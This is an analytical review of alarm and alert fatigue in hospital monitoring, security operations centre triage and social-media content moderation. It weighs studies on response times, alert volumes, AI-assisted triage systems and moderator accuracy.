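Concern about this load grew after a patient's death at a prestigious American hospital became public in 2010. The patient's monitor had raised several low-heart-rate alarms before the heart stopped, but nobody on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Drew and colleagues quote the federal regulator, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which called this "indicative of alarm fatigue which contributed to the patient's death". The regulator inferred fatigue from the nurses' failure to recall the alarms, but nurses might give the same account if they had become habituated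 to the sound, been too busy to notice it, or heard it and taken it for another false alarm.

### Two video studies of response times

Bonafide and colleagues tested whether nurses respond more slowly after many non-actionable alarms. They mounted up to six cameras in each patient's room and filmed 40 children and 36 nurses for 210 hours. For potentially critical alarms that went off when no clinician was in the room, they measured how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a door or window. They compared this time with the number of non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous 120 minutes.

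| Non-actionable alarms in previous 120 minutes | Intensive care: median response | Intensive care: time by which nurses had answered 75% | Ward: median response | Ward: time by which nurses had answered 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, the median response time was ten times as long in the highest group as in the lowest. On the ward, the median hardly changed, and the difference was in the slowest responses. Response times rose significantly in both places in a statistical model of the full range of times.

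Alarm fatigue would produce this result, but other explanations are possible. The sample was too small for the team to adjust for the nurse's other patients or the severity of the child's illness. The highest group contained only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, and only the top 5% of patients had alarm rates that high. If a nurse is busy elsewhere for an hour, each alarm in that hour counts as a slow response, and each non-actionable one raises the count of non-actionable alarms for those that follow. A few long absences could therefore explain much of the ward result.

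In 2017 Bonafide and colleagues published a larger study, which followed 100 children and 38 nurses on one medical unit through 551 hours of video. With more data, they could adjust for other influences. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, and non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). These factors did:

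| Factor | Faster response | Slower response |
|---|---|---|
| Type of alarm | Lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 min | Other: 10.4 min |
| Nurse's patients | One: 3.5 min | More than one: 10.6 min |
| Nurse's experience | Under a year: 4.4 min | A year or more: 8.8 min |
| Child's earlier alarms | One had needed intervention: 5.5 min | None had: 10.7 min |
| Family at the bedside | Absent: 6.3 min | Present: 11.7 min |

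Response time also increased by 15% with each hour of the nurse's shift, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. It rose from 6.1 minutes in the second hour to 14.1 in the eighth.

### Why the two studies may differ

The two results conflict less than they first appear to, because the 2017 study did not include intensive care, where the 2015 study found the clearest slowing, and on the ward, the 2015 study found that the typical response was no slower after 80 useless alarms than after a few.

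Workload could explain part of the remaining difference. A nurse with several patients is away from each of them for longer, and the 2015 study could not separate this from the effect of earlier alarms. Paine and colleagues found only one other study that linked alarm load to response time, which Voepel-Lewis and colleagues conducted on an adult surgical ward. Nurses there took 57.6 seconds to reach the patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to reach those with the fewest. They were no slower after more false alarms, although false alarms should have mattered most if the nurses had been learning to distrust the monitor.

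Alarms heard over months or years may also matter more than those of the previous two hours. This would fit the slower responses of experienced nurses, who have heard far more useless alarms. But experience may also help nurses tell which alarms can wait. One intensive care nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* said that "the longer you work, the more sensitive you become to alarms".

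Some evidence suggests that the Philadelphia nurses could tell which alarms were actionable. They took seven minutes on average to respond to alarms, but less than one minute for actionable ones, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* Bonafide said that "their intuition was correct", and HealthDay's *Nurse, What's Taking So Long?* (2017) reports that slow responses did not endanger any of the 100 children.

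Nurses have good reason to sort alarms this way. The monitors in the 2017 study raised about 21 alarms per child per hour, so a nurse with three such patients would hear more than one a minute. Only about 1 in 235 was actionable. If missing an actionable alarm were only as bad as making an unnecessary trip, the threshold formula would have a nurse go only when the other evidence was at least 234 times more likely for an actionable alarm than for a useless one. A missed cardiac arrest is far worse than an unnecessary trip, so the real threshold should be much lower. But each trip also takes the nurse away from another patient, who may need help more.

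Nurses have several clues about whether an alarm is urgent. Alarms for serious events sound different, a child who needed help earlier is more likely to need it again, and a parent at the bedside may call out if something is wrong. The nurses' slower responses when family were present may therefore have been sensible, though some parents would not recognise a dangerous change.

The evidence that nurses sort alarms well has two weaknesses. First, it includes only 50 actionable alarms, so even if none of the delays caused harm, the true rate of harmful delays could be as high as about 6%. Second, a nurse's response time may affect whether an alarm counts as actionable. Suppose a child's oxygen falls and then recovers within five minutes. A nurse who arrives in 30 seconds may give oxygen, which makes the alarm actionable under the 2015 definition, but one who arrives after ten minutes finds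 nothing to treat. Reviewers could still decide that the later nurse should have intervened, but they might not always do so.

The slowing over a shift is probably the best evidence of fatigue in either study. It doesn't fit the classic vigilance decrement well, because nurses move between many tasks instead of watching one display. They may have been tired, or they may have learned during the day which children's alarms were usually false. If they were tired, shorter shifts might help, and they should also have become slower to answer actionable alarms. The study had only 50 actionable alarms spread over all the hours, too few to test this well.

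Studies elsewhere also suggest that nurses respond selectively. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff confirmed severe alarms on the monitor after a median of 11 seconds and milder ones after 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms per hour added one second to the median for severe alarms, but only about five extra alarms per hour added a second for milder ones. Overloaded staff therefore seem to delay less urgent work. However, confirming an alarm doesn't show that someone assessed the patient, and Johansson and colleagues did not know which alarms were true.

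Some alarms end before anyone could reach the patient. For *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (2017), Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues filmed the rooms of ten newborns in a Dutch intensive care unit for about 2,400 hours. Nurses outside the room came within 90 seconds for only 26% of critical alarms. But half of the low-oxygen alarms lasted ten seconds or less, and half of the slow-heartbeat alarms lasted six seconds or less. Nurses were more likely to come if an alarm continued, and they responded faster to unstable infants than to chronically ill ones. The low response rate may therefore reflect fairly good judgement, though Joshi and colleagues did not assess whether the unanswered alarms needed a visit.

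### Whether fewer alarms bring faster responses

Harlem Hospital Center in New York tried to restore nurses' attention by reducing alarms in its 20-bed adult intensive care unit. Staff audited the alarms and changed the default settings on heart monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators, which produced the most. They also held training sessions on the new limits and the need to respond quickly to the remaining alarms.

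During an alarm-reduction project, alarms fell from 4.5 per patient per hour to about 2 after one month and 1.3 after four, according to The Hospitalist's *Alarm reductions don't improve ICU response times*. But the share of responses that came within 60 seconds also fell, from 60% after one month to 12% after four. Afua Kunadu, who presented the project in 2017, attributed this to years of conditioning in which staff had learned that most alarms were not actionable. She thought they might take years to unlearn it.

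Another possibility is that nurses still had little reason to hurry. Kunadu cited earlier studies in which as many as 99% of alarms led to no intervention. If 1% of Harlem's original alarms needed action, and the new settings removed none of those, the share that needed action would have risen only to about 3.5%. Nurses who assumed an alarm could wait would still have been right about 96 times out of 100. In that case, more time alone would not have solved the problem, because the remaining alarms were still too unreliable.

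The fall from 60% to 12% is uncertain. The Hospitalist gives no figure from before the programme, and the training may have temporarily raised the first month's result. Medical Xpress' *You rang?* (2017) reports only that response time did not improve and that observers collected the data in 20-minute sessions. At 1.3 alarms per patient-hour, a full unit would produce about nine alarms per session, so the percentages may be based on few alarms. The project also had no comparison unit and timed responses to all alarms, not just the actionable ones.

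At Harlem, a large reduction in alarms, together with training, did not make responses faster within four months. This counts against the claim that fewer alarms are enough to restore attention. Reducing alarms can still be useful, because it also means fewer interruptions and less noise for patients.

A children's hospital had a better result with a similar reduction. Philips' *Time series evaluation of improvement interventions to reduce alarm notifications* (2026), a summary of a 2020 study by Pater and colleagues, reports that the hospital cut alarm notifications from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day, and that responses became faster and more appropriate. Safety outcomes did not change. Philips, which sells patient monitors, gives no response times and mentions the faster responses together with nurses' satisfaction, so they may be the nurses' impression rather than a measurement.

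### Trials that measure responses or patient outcomes

In *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026), Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão reviewed nine studies of clinical alarm management published between 2021 and 2025 and found that they rarely assessed patient outcomes. Most were observational studies or local improvement projects. In one study, adjusting alarm limits to individual patients increased the number of alarms. Ferreira and colleagues warn against treating a change in alarm frequency as a change in safety.

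*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, an earlier before-and-after study, graded nurses' responses to alarms. It counted a response as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the patient's signs, and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. The share of effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after nurses received a manual on handling alarms. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have had other causes.

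*Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 115 intensive care nurses in Istanbul that included a comparison group. In one unit, the researchers placed a laminated checklist under every monitor for 15 days. It reminded nurses to check the monitor and its alarm settings. Average response times fell from 43 to 35 seconds for low-priority alarms, from 36 to 30 for medium ones and from 13 to 10 for critical ones. Repeated alarms decreased only slightly, so a lighter load probably does not explain the faster responses.

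This is weak evidence that a reminder can speed up responses without a large cut in alarms. The researchers did not assign nurses at random, and all the nurses with the checklist worked in the same unit. The comparison units had no critical alarms during the observations. Their average response to a medium-priority alarm was exactly 56.5 seconds both before and after the 15 days, with the same spread, which would be surprising in two separate 24-hour observations. The study did not measure harm to patients.

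Randomized trials could provide better evidence. The trial database Syfrah (2026) lists one in India, completed in April 2026, that planned to enrol 896 patients. During four weeks of the trial, a device silenced audible alarms and sent them to the headset of the staff member responsible for each patient's bed. The researchers planned to compare this period with four weeks of ordinary alarms, measuring response time and delirium, a state of acute confusion common in intensive care. The system's maker sponsored the trial. Pressing a button on the headset could count as a response, so a shorter response time would not necessarily mean that anyone reached the patient sooner.

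A trial in Saint-Étienne, France, comes closer to measuring whether fewer alarms are safe. It aims to randomly assign 514 intensive care patients either to a protocol that restricts alarms or to usual care, in which the nurse decides how to manage them. The two main outcomes are the number of alarms per day and how long patients' heart rate, blood pressure or oxygen stays at potentially dangerous levels (Syfrah, 2023). The second outcome should show whether restricting alarms leaves patients in danger for longer. The researchers will also record response times and serious adverse events, and they expect to finish in early 2028.

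## Alert triage in security operations centres

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organization's computers and networks for attacks. Its software raises an alert when activity matches a rule, for example when one machine tries to connect to hundreds of others within seconds. In triage, a first-line analyst gathers evidence and either closes the alert as harmless or escalates it to a more experienced colleague. As with bedside monitors, most alerts need no action, but in a SOC the attackers behind the harmful ones are trying to avoid detection.

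For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres, most of them in Britain. Their account suggests incentives can distort triage even when analysts are rested. Some centres assess analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards quick dismissal. Analysts who monitor other companies' networks have the opposite incentive, and several said they or their colleagues escalated doubtful alerts for fear of fines or looking incompetent.

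### Alert volumes

The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois has a nine-person security team. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million alerts that the centre's network monitor raised between 2018 and 2022. The monitor averaged about 135,000 alerts a day until August 2020, and 25,000 a day from December 2020. In the later period, a router automatically blocked the source of 45% of alerts, leaving about 13,800 a day for the analysts.

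*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) cites a working rate of 12 alerts per hour. At that rate, 13,800 alerts a day would fill 143 eight-hour shifts, so nine people could not have examined most of them individually, however attentive they were.

Yang and colleagues sorted the alerts from the later period by cause:

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
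| Attempted attack that failed | 27% |
| Harmless activity that correctly matched a rule | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

The 0.01% comes to 1,114 alerts. An analyst opening alerts at random would go through about 13,000 to find one of them, which would take over 1,000 hours. Attacks were even rarer than this suggests, because a single break-in in November 2021 set off 1,101 alerts and so probably accounts for nearly all of the 1,114.

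In that break-in, the first alert came at 3:44 in the morning, within minutes of the intruder getting in, and an analyst recognised the attack at 7:11. Fatigue may not have caused the delay, since more of NCSA's attacks began outside working hours than within them, and discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning, when more staff were working. Better answers to alerts would not have caught every attack, because the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 that succeeded in the period.

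Many popular statistics about security alerts come from companies that sell security software. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux* traces one of them, that 37% of organizations receive more than 10,000 alerts a month, to a survey by the vendor FireEye. Security Magazine cites a 2022 industry survey in which 79% of respondents had more than 500 cloud-security alerts open each day. The 99% in the title of the paper by Alahmadi and colleagues is one analyst's estimate, and they did not measure a rate. Their paper is still often used to support the claim that 99% of alerts are false, and Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, cite it as empirical evidence for that claim.

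### True alerts with harmless causes

The analyst's 99% also included many alerts that were technically correct. When Alahmadi and colleagues asked what counted as a false positive, interviewees distinguished alerts that fired without a real security event from "benign triggers", where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule may detect an outdated version of Java on a machine that the company has decided to keep. This distinction may explain why analysts in an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues did not regard false positives as a major problem, even though 12 of the 20 practitioners in Alahmadi's survey found the number of alerts overwhelming.

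False alerts and benign triggers need different remedies. A more accurate detector would reduce false alerts, but it would still flag benign triggers such as the old copy of Java. Analysts have to know the organization to dismiss those. One team investigated a flood of unusual traffic before learning that someone had installed a new security tool without telling them. Records of planned changes would have let the team dismiss that alert quickly.

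A centre can also silence a rule, but some rules are too important to switch off. One interviewee had a customer that sold a folding "drop table". Every sale set off an alert for a database attack, because the phrase is also a command that deletes part of a database. An exception for that one product might work, but according to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), exceptions accumulate in detection rules and persist, so one written for an old machine could later hide an attack.

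Interviewees also distrusted alerts that came without an explanation. Alahmadi and colleagues argue that tedious checking leads to burnout and eventually desensitization. This is plausible, but the interviews recorded analysts' perceptions and did not test whether they missed more attacks.

### An experiment on false-alert rates

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested the answers of 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington. They recruited them through computing students' email lists, two security courses and the university's IT security office. Each volunteer played a junior analyst and judged 50 alerts about "impossible travel", in which one user logs in from two cities within too short a time to travel between them. The alerts came from a dataset that Roden and Layman (2020), in *Cry Wolf*,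 had derived from real alerts at the university.

Layman and Roden randomly assigned each participant a set of alerts, of which either 50% or 86% were false. Participants could consult a guide with travel times and advice on judging alerts. Nobody told them how reliable the alerts were or whether their answers were right. Layman and Roden excluded one person from the analysis for failing an attention check. Precision, as used below, is the share of escalated alerts that were true.

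| | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| True and false alerts shown | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
| Median precision | 80% | 33% |
| Median time for the whole task | 13.4 min | 18.8 min |
| Median catch rate | 83% | 86% |
| Mean catch rate | 78% | 69% |
| Mean share of all answers correct | 75% | 76% |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in catch rate was not.

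The rarity of true alerts is enough to explain the fall in precision, so the fall doesn't show that false alerts made people's judgement worse. The averages imply that participants correctly closed about 72% of false alerts in the 50% group and 77% in the 86% group. If someone with the 50% group's average performance had judged the other group's alerts, they would have escalated about 5.5 of the 7 true alerts and 12 of the 43 false ones. Their precision would have been 31%, almost the same as the 33% observed.

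The extra time is harder to interpret. Layman and Roden suggest that participants put more effort into checking an unreliable system, or saw too few true alerts to learn what one looked like. But false alerts may simply take longer to judge. If every true alert took 8 seconds and every false one 24, the average would be 16 seconds in the 50% group and 22 in the 86% group, close to the observed 15.6 and 21.4. Layman and Roden did not compare times for true and false alerts.

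The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect on detection, since the mean catch rate was nine points lower in the 86% group and each person there saw only seven true alerts. It also lasted under an hour, so it could not test what happens over a shift or a year. Even in the 86% group, 14% of alerts were true, about 1,800 times the share at NCSA. Layman and Roden cite a phishing experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people became worse at detecting malicious emails as these became rarer.

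Lack of practice could contribute to such a decline. In an experiment by Dutt and colleagues, also cited by Layman and Roden, people who trained on alerts that were 52% true later caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms on the same test than people who trained on alerts that were 12% true. Training on more examples of real attacks might therefore help where rest would not. In *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, Layman and colleagues, 2019), however, Roden argues, partly from personal experience, that frequent false alerts teach analysts what normal activity looks like.

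### The Target breach

In late 2013, attackers stole 40 million payment-card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million people from the American retailer Target. Writers on alert fatigue often cite the case because Target's software had detected the attackers in time.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the breach from press reports and expert analyses. Around 28 November, Target's antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on a server. On 30 November, the attackers installed malware there to send out the stolen data, and a newer detection system from FireEye raised an alert. According to Riley, Elgin and colleagues (2014) in Bloomberg Businessweek, analysts in Bangalore saw the alert and notified the security centre in Minneapolis, which did not react. FireEye's system raised more alerts around midnight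 on 2 December, when the attackers updated their malware. Data began leaving the network that day, and the theft continued for about two weeks. Target's executives said they learned of the breach from the Justice Department on 12 December.

The reviewers in Bangalore therefore gave the right answer, and the mistake came after they escalated the alert. Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms* reports Target's statement that its team evaluated the activity and decided it "did not warrant immediate follow up". If so, someone considered the alert and misjudged it. Target had an interest in describing the failure this way, but the people Bloomberg interviewed could not explain the failure, according to Dice's *Target Bosses Ignored IT Alert of Impending Breach* (2014).

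The evidence for fatigue is thin. The Senate staff suggest only that Target's team could have mistaken the alert for a false one if the system raised alerts often. These accounts don't establish how many alerts the Minneapolis team was handling or how many earlier ones had been false. Target had also switched off a function that would have deleted the malware automatically. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) cites experts quoted by Reuters, who said that most FireEye customers did the same because the function wrongly flagged legitimate data. This suggests that customers distrusted automatic deletion, but it doesn't show why Target's analysts dismissed this alert.

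Poor evidence may have mattered as much as the number of alerts. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", which gave little idea of the danger. Two products had also flagged the same server within days, and an analyst who saw both warnings together would have had a much stronger reason to act. Showing both warnings on one screen might have helped even a tired analyst, without reducing the number of alerts.

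### Defining and measuring the decline

In their 2026 survey of alert screening, Ndichu and colleagues propose three measures that could replace such guesswork: the share of alerts left without a decision (the uninvestigated rate), the loss of accuracy over a shift, and the false-positive rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless alerts that the analyst labels malicious, so it measures the analyst's mistakes rather than the detector's. Alert fatigue is present if any of the three exceeds a limit suited to the centre.

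These measures can miss the worst case, in which an analyst starts the shift well but ends it closing every alert unread. The uninvestigated rate would be zero because every alert received a decision, the analyst would stop raising false positives, and accuracy would barely fall because true attacks are so rare. The measures can also indicate fatigue where there is none. A centre with nine people and 13,800 alerts a day could have a high uninvestigated rate even if everyone were fresh. Adding the catch rate would fix the first problem, and comparing the start and end of a shift under the same workload would help with the second.

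Ndichu and colleagues cite interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues, and reports from practitioners, as evidence that decisions get worse, but neither measures accuracy over a shift. Yang and colleagues measured alerts in a working centre but did not grade analysts' decisions on them. Layman and Roden did grade decisions, but in a short laboratory task. The workload in real centres is therefore much better documented than any decline in the quality of answers.

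### What automation removes and leaves

Attackers can also overload analysts on purpose, a threat that *RADAMS* (2021) addresses. Automation is an obvious response whenever there are far more alerts than people can read.

NCSA's blocking router, a fairly simple automated system used in a working centre, handled 45% of alerts without human involvement, but about two in five of those were benign triggers, such as scans by outside security companies. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the router and never documented. Such mistakes do little harm when the blocked party is a scanner, but could do much more if it were a customer.

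NCSA's monitor also combined related alerts into summaries, which shortened the queue but removed information that analysts needed. A summary might record that someone had scanned 200 machines but not which ones, and Yang and colleagues could initially identify the targeted machine in only 52% of alerts.

More ambitious systems try to reproduce analysts' judgement. Wei and colleagues describe one called AACT, which learns from analysts' past actions to close benign alerts and escalate critical ones. They say that such systems have reduced workload while missing few true alerts, but they give no figures. If tired analysts routinely closed a certain kind of true alert, a system trained on their actions could learn to close it too.

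Wei and colleagues, some of whom work for the company Fluency Security, built CORTEX, a system that divides an investigation among several AI agents, which look up evidence and then write a report. On recorded cases from real centres, CORTEX had a false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. CORTEX took a median of 152 seconds per alert, compared with 45 for the single agent.

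If CORTEX wrongly escalated 14.2% of the harmless alerts left at NCSA, people would still receive about 1,950 a day. That is an 86% reduction, but reviewing them at 12 an hour would fill 20 shifts. These alerts might also take longer than average, because the system would already have closed the easy ones.

Wei and colleagues do not report how many true alerts CORTEX closed. They report an F1 score, which combines precision and catch rate, of 0.78 for alerts that needed action, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 64% to 100%. Even the exact rate would not show how many attacks the system missed, because some attacks raise many more alerts than others. If a system closed 99% of the 1,101 alerts from NCSA's 2021 break-in, analysts could still find the break-in from the remaining 11, but they could miss an attack that raised only one alert.

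Analysts also have to interpret the information displayed about the alerts that remain. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, consider a display that shows how likely an alert is to be malicious. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a wasted investigation, the analyst should escalate at any probability above 1/11, or about 9%. In their simulation, an analyst who waited for 70% missed more attacks. But they programmed the 70% threshold into the simulation and did not test whether real analysts would wait that long.

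Someone also has to check the alerts that the system closes. At NCSA's base rate, if a system caught 90% of true alerts and wrongly escalated 14.2% of harmless ones, only about 1 in 110,000 closed alerts would be a missed attack. Finding one by random re-checking would take an analyst more than 9,000 hours, so planting test attacks is a more practical way to estimate the share of attacks the system catches.

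## Content-moderation queues

With enough evidence, a security analyst can usually tell whether an attack took place. Content moderators, who decide whether social media posts break a platform's rules, can disagree even when they have all the evidence. Platforms often score a moderator by checking whether a second person gives the same answer, which makes it hard to distinguish a tired moderator from one who reads the rules differently.

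### How a post reaches a moderator

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish figures on their moderation. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers January to June 2025, describes three ways a post can reach a human reviewer: a user reports it, software selects it, or someone appeals an earlier decision. The software ranks posts by how severe the harm could be, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule.

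Facebook sorts posts into queues by their attributes, such as possible hate speech in one country, according to *QUEST* (2021), a paper on the company's system for simulating these queues. A reviewer can clear a post, act against it (for example by removing it) or pass it to another reviewer. Reviewers who find a violation also record which policy the post broke.

Software automatically removed 81% of the 23.8 million ordinary posts that Facebook took down in the EU in those six months, with no reviewer involved. Bullying, hateful conduct, and violence and incitement made up half of the remaining removals but only 4% of the automated ones. People therefore handle many of the cases where meaning depends on context.

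### Quotas and audits

Moderators often have only seconds for each case. The University of Queensland (2025) describes an interview study in which moderators in India routinely received about 1,500 items per eight-hour shift, which allows about 19 seconds for each, without breaks. The moderators commonly chose whichever decision took the least time. According to NRI Affairs, one told the researchers that they would never recommend showing a post to fewer people because it took too long. A rested moderator with the same quota would have the same reason to avoid that option.

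Two former TikTok moderators made similar allegations in an American lawsuit. They said moderators had to judge each video within 25 seconds and with more than 80% accuracy, and that their pay depended on performance (WVTF, 2022). Gizmodo adds that moderators had about 100 possible tags to consider in that time.

Platforms audit these answers. Meta re-reviews random samples of its moderators' decisions. *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019) reports that moderators at Cognizant, a Facebook contractor, started with a score of 100 and risked their jobs if it fell below 95. Cognizant's Tampa site regularly missed a 98% target, according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay.

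A Cognizant employee quoted by Futurism objected that "accuracy is only judged by agreement", so if a moderator and an auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the moderator would be marked correct. Rules could also change several times a day, and either the moderator or the auditor might be using an old version. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2024) found that disputes with auditors took up moderators' time and attention, so audits can add to their load.

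### How often moderators disagree

*Venire* (2024), a paper on a tool for Reddit's volunteer moderators, identifies only two studies that directly measured how often such moderators disagree. The rates were 23% and 13%, compared with 28% and 26% when researchers checked the moderators' answers against what had happened to the same comments on the live site. The gap might reflect worse decisions in a live queue, but the live decisions may also have drawn on context missing from the studies.

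Agreement looks much higher in a random sample of posts. For *HateDay* (2024), three trained annotators labelled tweets from a single day, and all three agreed on 93.4% of them. But most tweets are harmless, and people rarely disagree about those. Kappa corrects for this by discounting the agreement expected by chance. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators agreed on more than 97% of tweets when asked whether they were scams, yet the average kappa across languages was 0.25. For hate speech it was 0.50, which researchers usually call moderate.

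The disagreements are concentrated in certain kinds of post. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators of Bluesky posts agreed on every post in a "safe" group but disagreed on 163 posts in a group that had been moderated. Most of these disputes concerned rude, intolerant or threatening content.

Written rules reduce disagreement but don't eliminate it. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) asked annotators to judge Arabic posts that Facebook had removed. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.37 when they gave personal opinions and 0.52 when they applied Facebook's rules.

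### One post, two moderators and an audit

Suppose someone comments on a football match against a foreign team: "These rats should go back where they came from." The platform bans comparing people to animals because of their nationality, but allows insults aimed at football fans. One moderator, early in a shift, reads the whole thread, decides the writer means the visiting fans, and leaves the comment up. Another, at the end of a shift, sees the word "rats" and removes the comment without opening the thread.

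An auditor then decides that "where they came from" refers to nationality, so the comment should be removed. The auditor marks the careful moderator wrong and the careless one right, though a different auditor might have done the reverse.

Even across many posts, agreement with an auditor may not show which moderators are careful. Suppose 60% of careful people would remove a certain kind of post and 40% would leave it up, and that the auditor is careful and does not see the moderator's answer. A careful moderator then agrees with the auditor 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A moderator who flips a coin agrees 50% of the time, and one who removes every such post unread agrees 60% of the time. Reliably telling the careful moderator from the coin-flipper would take nearly 10,000 audited posts from each.

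If 10% of the queue is this contested and the rest is clear, a moderator who makes no mistakes on the clear posts scores 95.2% on average by judging the contested posts carefully and 95.0% by guessing on them. If more than about 4% of posts were this contested, even the careful moderator could not expect to reach a 98% target.

Fatigue would be easier to see on clear posts, where a careful moderator should score close to 100%. Auditing clear and ambiguous posts separately could therefore reveal a decline in accuracy that a combined score would hide.

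### Reversals on appeal

Appeals provide another check. Across platforms in the EU, users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems in the Digital Services Act's first two years, and about 30% were overturned, according to Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. At Facebook, the number of posts restored after an appeal in the first half of 2025 was 35% of the number of appeals against removal, but this varied greatly by type of content:

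| Type of content | Removals made automatically | Posts restored, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16% |

The last column is approximate because some restored posts were appealed in an earlier period. It also doesn't measure moderators' error rate, because the figures combine removals by people and by software, and users choose which decisions to appeal. The low rate for hateful conduct could mean that the first decisions were good, or that second reviewers saw no clear reason to overrule a judgement call. Meta cautions that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored".

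Outside reviewers disagreed with platforms more often. Appeals Centre Europe judges whether platforms' decisions followed their own rules, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers six platforms. The centre overturned 59% of the 2,907 decisions whose content it could review, including 70% of those that left up posts reported as hate speech. These cases came from people and organizations who cared enough to pursue a dispute, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary decisions.

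Platforms don't always implement outside rulings. Facebook received 491 decisions from bodies of this kind in the first half of 2025, and 295 went against it. Meta says it implemented the decisions in 32% of disputes.

Meta's audits would be more informative than appeals because they sample decisions at random. But its Facebook report gives no accuracy indicator for human reviewers, only one for automation: people or software later reversed 4.1% of automated actions on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of content in one quarter, but that is a share of everything people posted, most of which no moderator saw.

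### Whether answers get worse under load

Psychological harm is the best-known problem in moderation work. The NYU centre reports that watching the worst content leaves many moderators emotionally debilitated. This harm is serious even if their answers stay accurate, and a moderator who sees only dull, harmless posts could still lose accuracy by working too fast. Counselling might help with distress, clearer rules with disagreement, and a lower quota with overload.

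There is much less evidence on whether accuracy falls under load. In interviews by TaskUs, a company that employs moderators, some moderators worried that rushing through borderline posts lowered their accuracy scores. But careful moderators are most likely to disagree with auditors on those posts too. In *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement* (2020), Facebook researchers Nguyen, Shi and colleagues distinguish mistakes caused by ambiguous guidelines from simple mistakes, which they say commonly result from "fatigue or pressure". They don't report how error rates change with hours worked.

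Some experiments come closer:

- **Repetition.** Professional moderators rated claims as more accurate when they had seen them before, according to TaskUs' *The Hidden Impact of Misinformation on Moderators*. Prompting them to think about accuracy countered the effect. The experiment tested belief in claims, not decisions about a platform's rules.
- **Order.** Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found in three crowdsourced datasets that the previous item affected how people labelled the next one. This can happen to someone who isn't tired.
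- **Past exposure.** People who had witnessed toxic content online had 22% lower odds of rating a new comment as toxic, while those who had been targets of it had 48% higher odds, according to *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021). Experience may have changed their standards, but neither group was necessarily wrong.

None of these studies followed moderators' catch rates through a shift, compared long queues with short ones, or tested whether moderators miss more violations when violations are rare, as people do in visual-search experiments. Research on moderation tools has often measured other things. *Towards a Better Modqueue* (2024), for example, develops measures of moderators' efficiency, workload and well-being, and leaves accuracy for later work.

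Platforms already hold much of the data needed to test how reviewers' judgments change over a shift. Facebook's CLARA system, which Nguyen and colleagues built, combines several reviewers' answers on the same post and estimates how often each reviewer is right, separately for violating and harmless posts. With the time of each decision, Facebook could calculate these rates for each hour of a shift and see whether reviewers get worse at telling the two kinds of post apart (a lower d′) or become more or less willing to call a post violating (a change in threshold).

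CLARA's weakness for this purpose is that it infers the right answer from the reviewers' own answers, sometimes along with a machine's score. If everyone working late makes the same mistake, CLARA could treat it as correct. Posts that arrive late in a shift may also be harder than earlier ones.

A better test would take posts that a rested panel had already judged and assign them at random to different hours and queue lengths. For contested posts, the platform could show the same moderator the same post twice, weeks apart. If moderators contradicted themselves more often late in a shift, that would be evidence of fatigue even if nobody knew the right answer.

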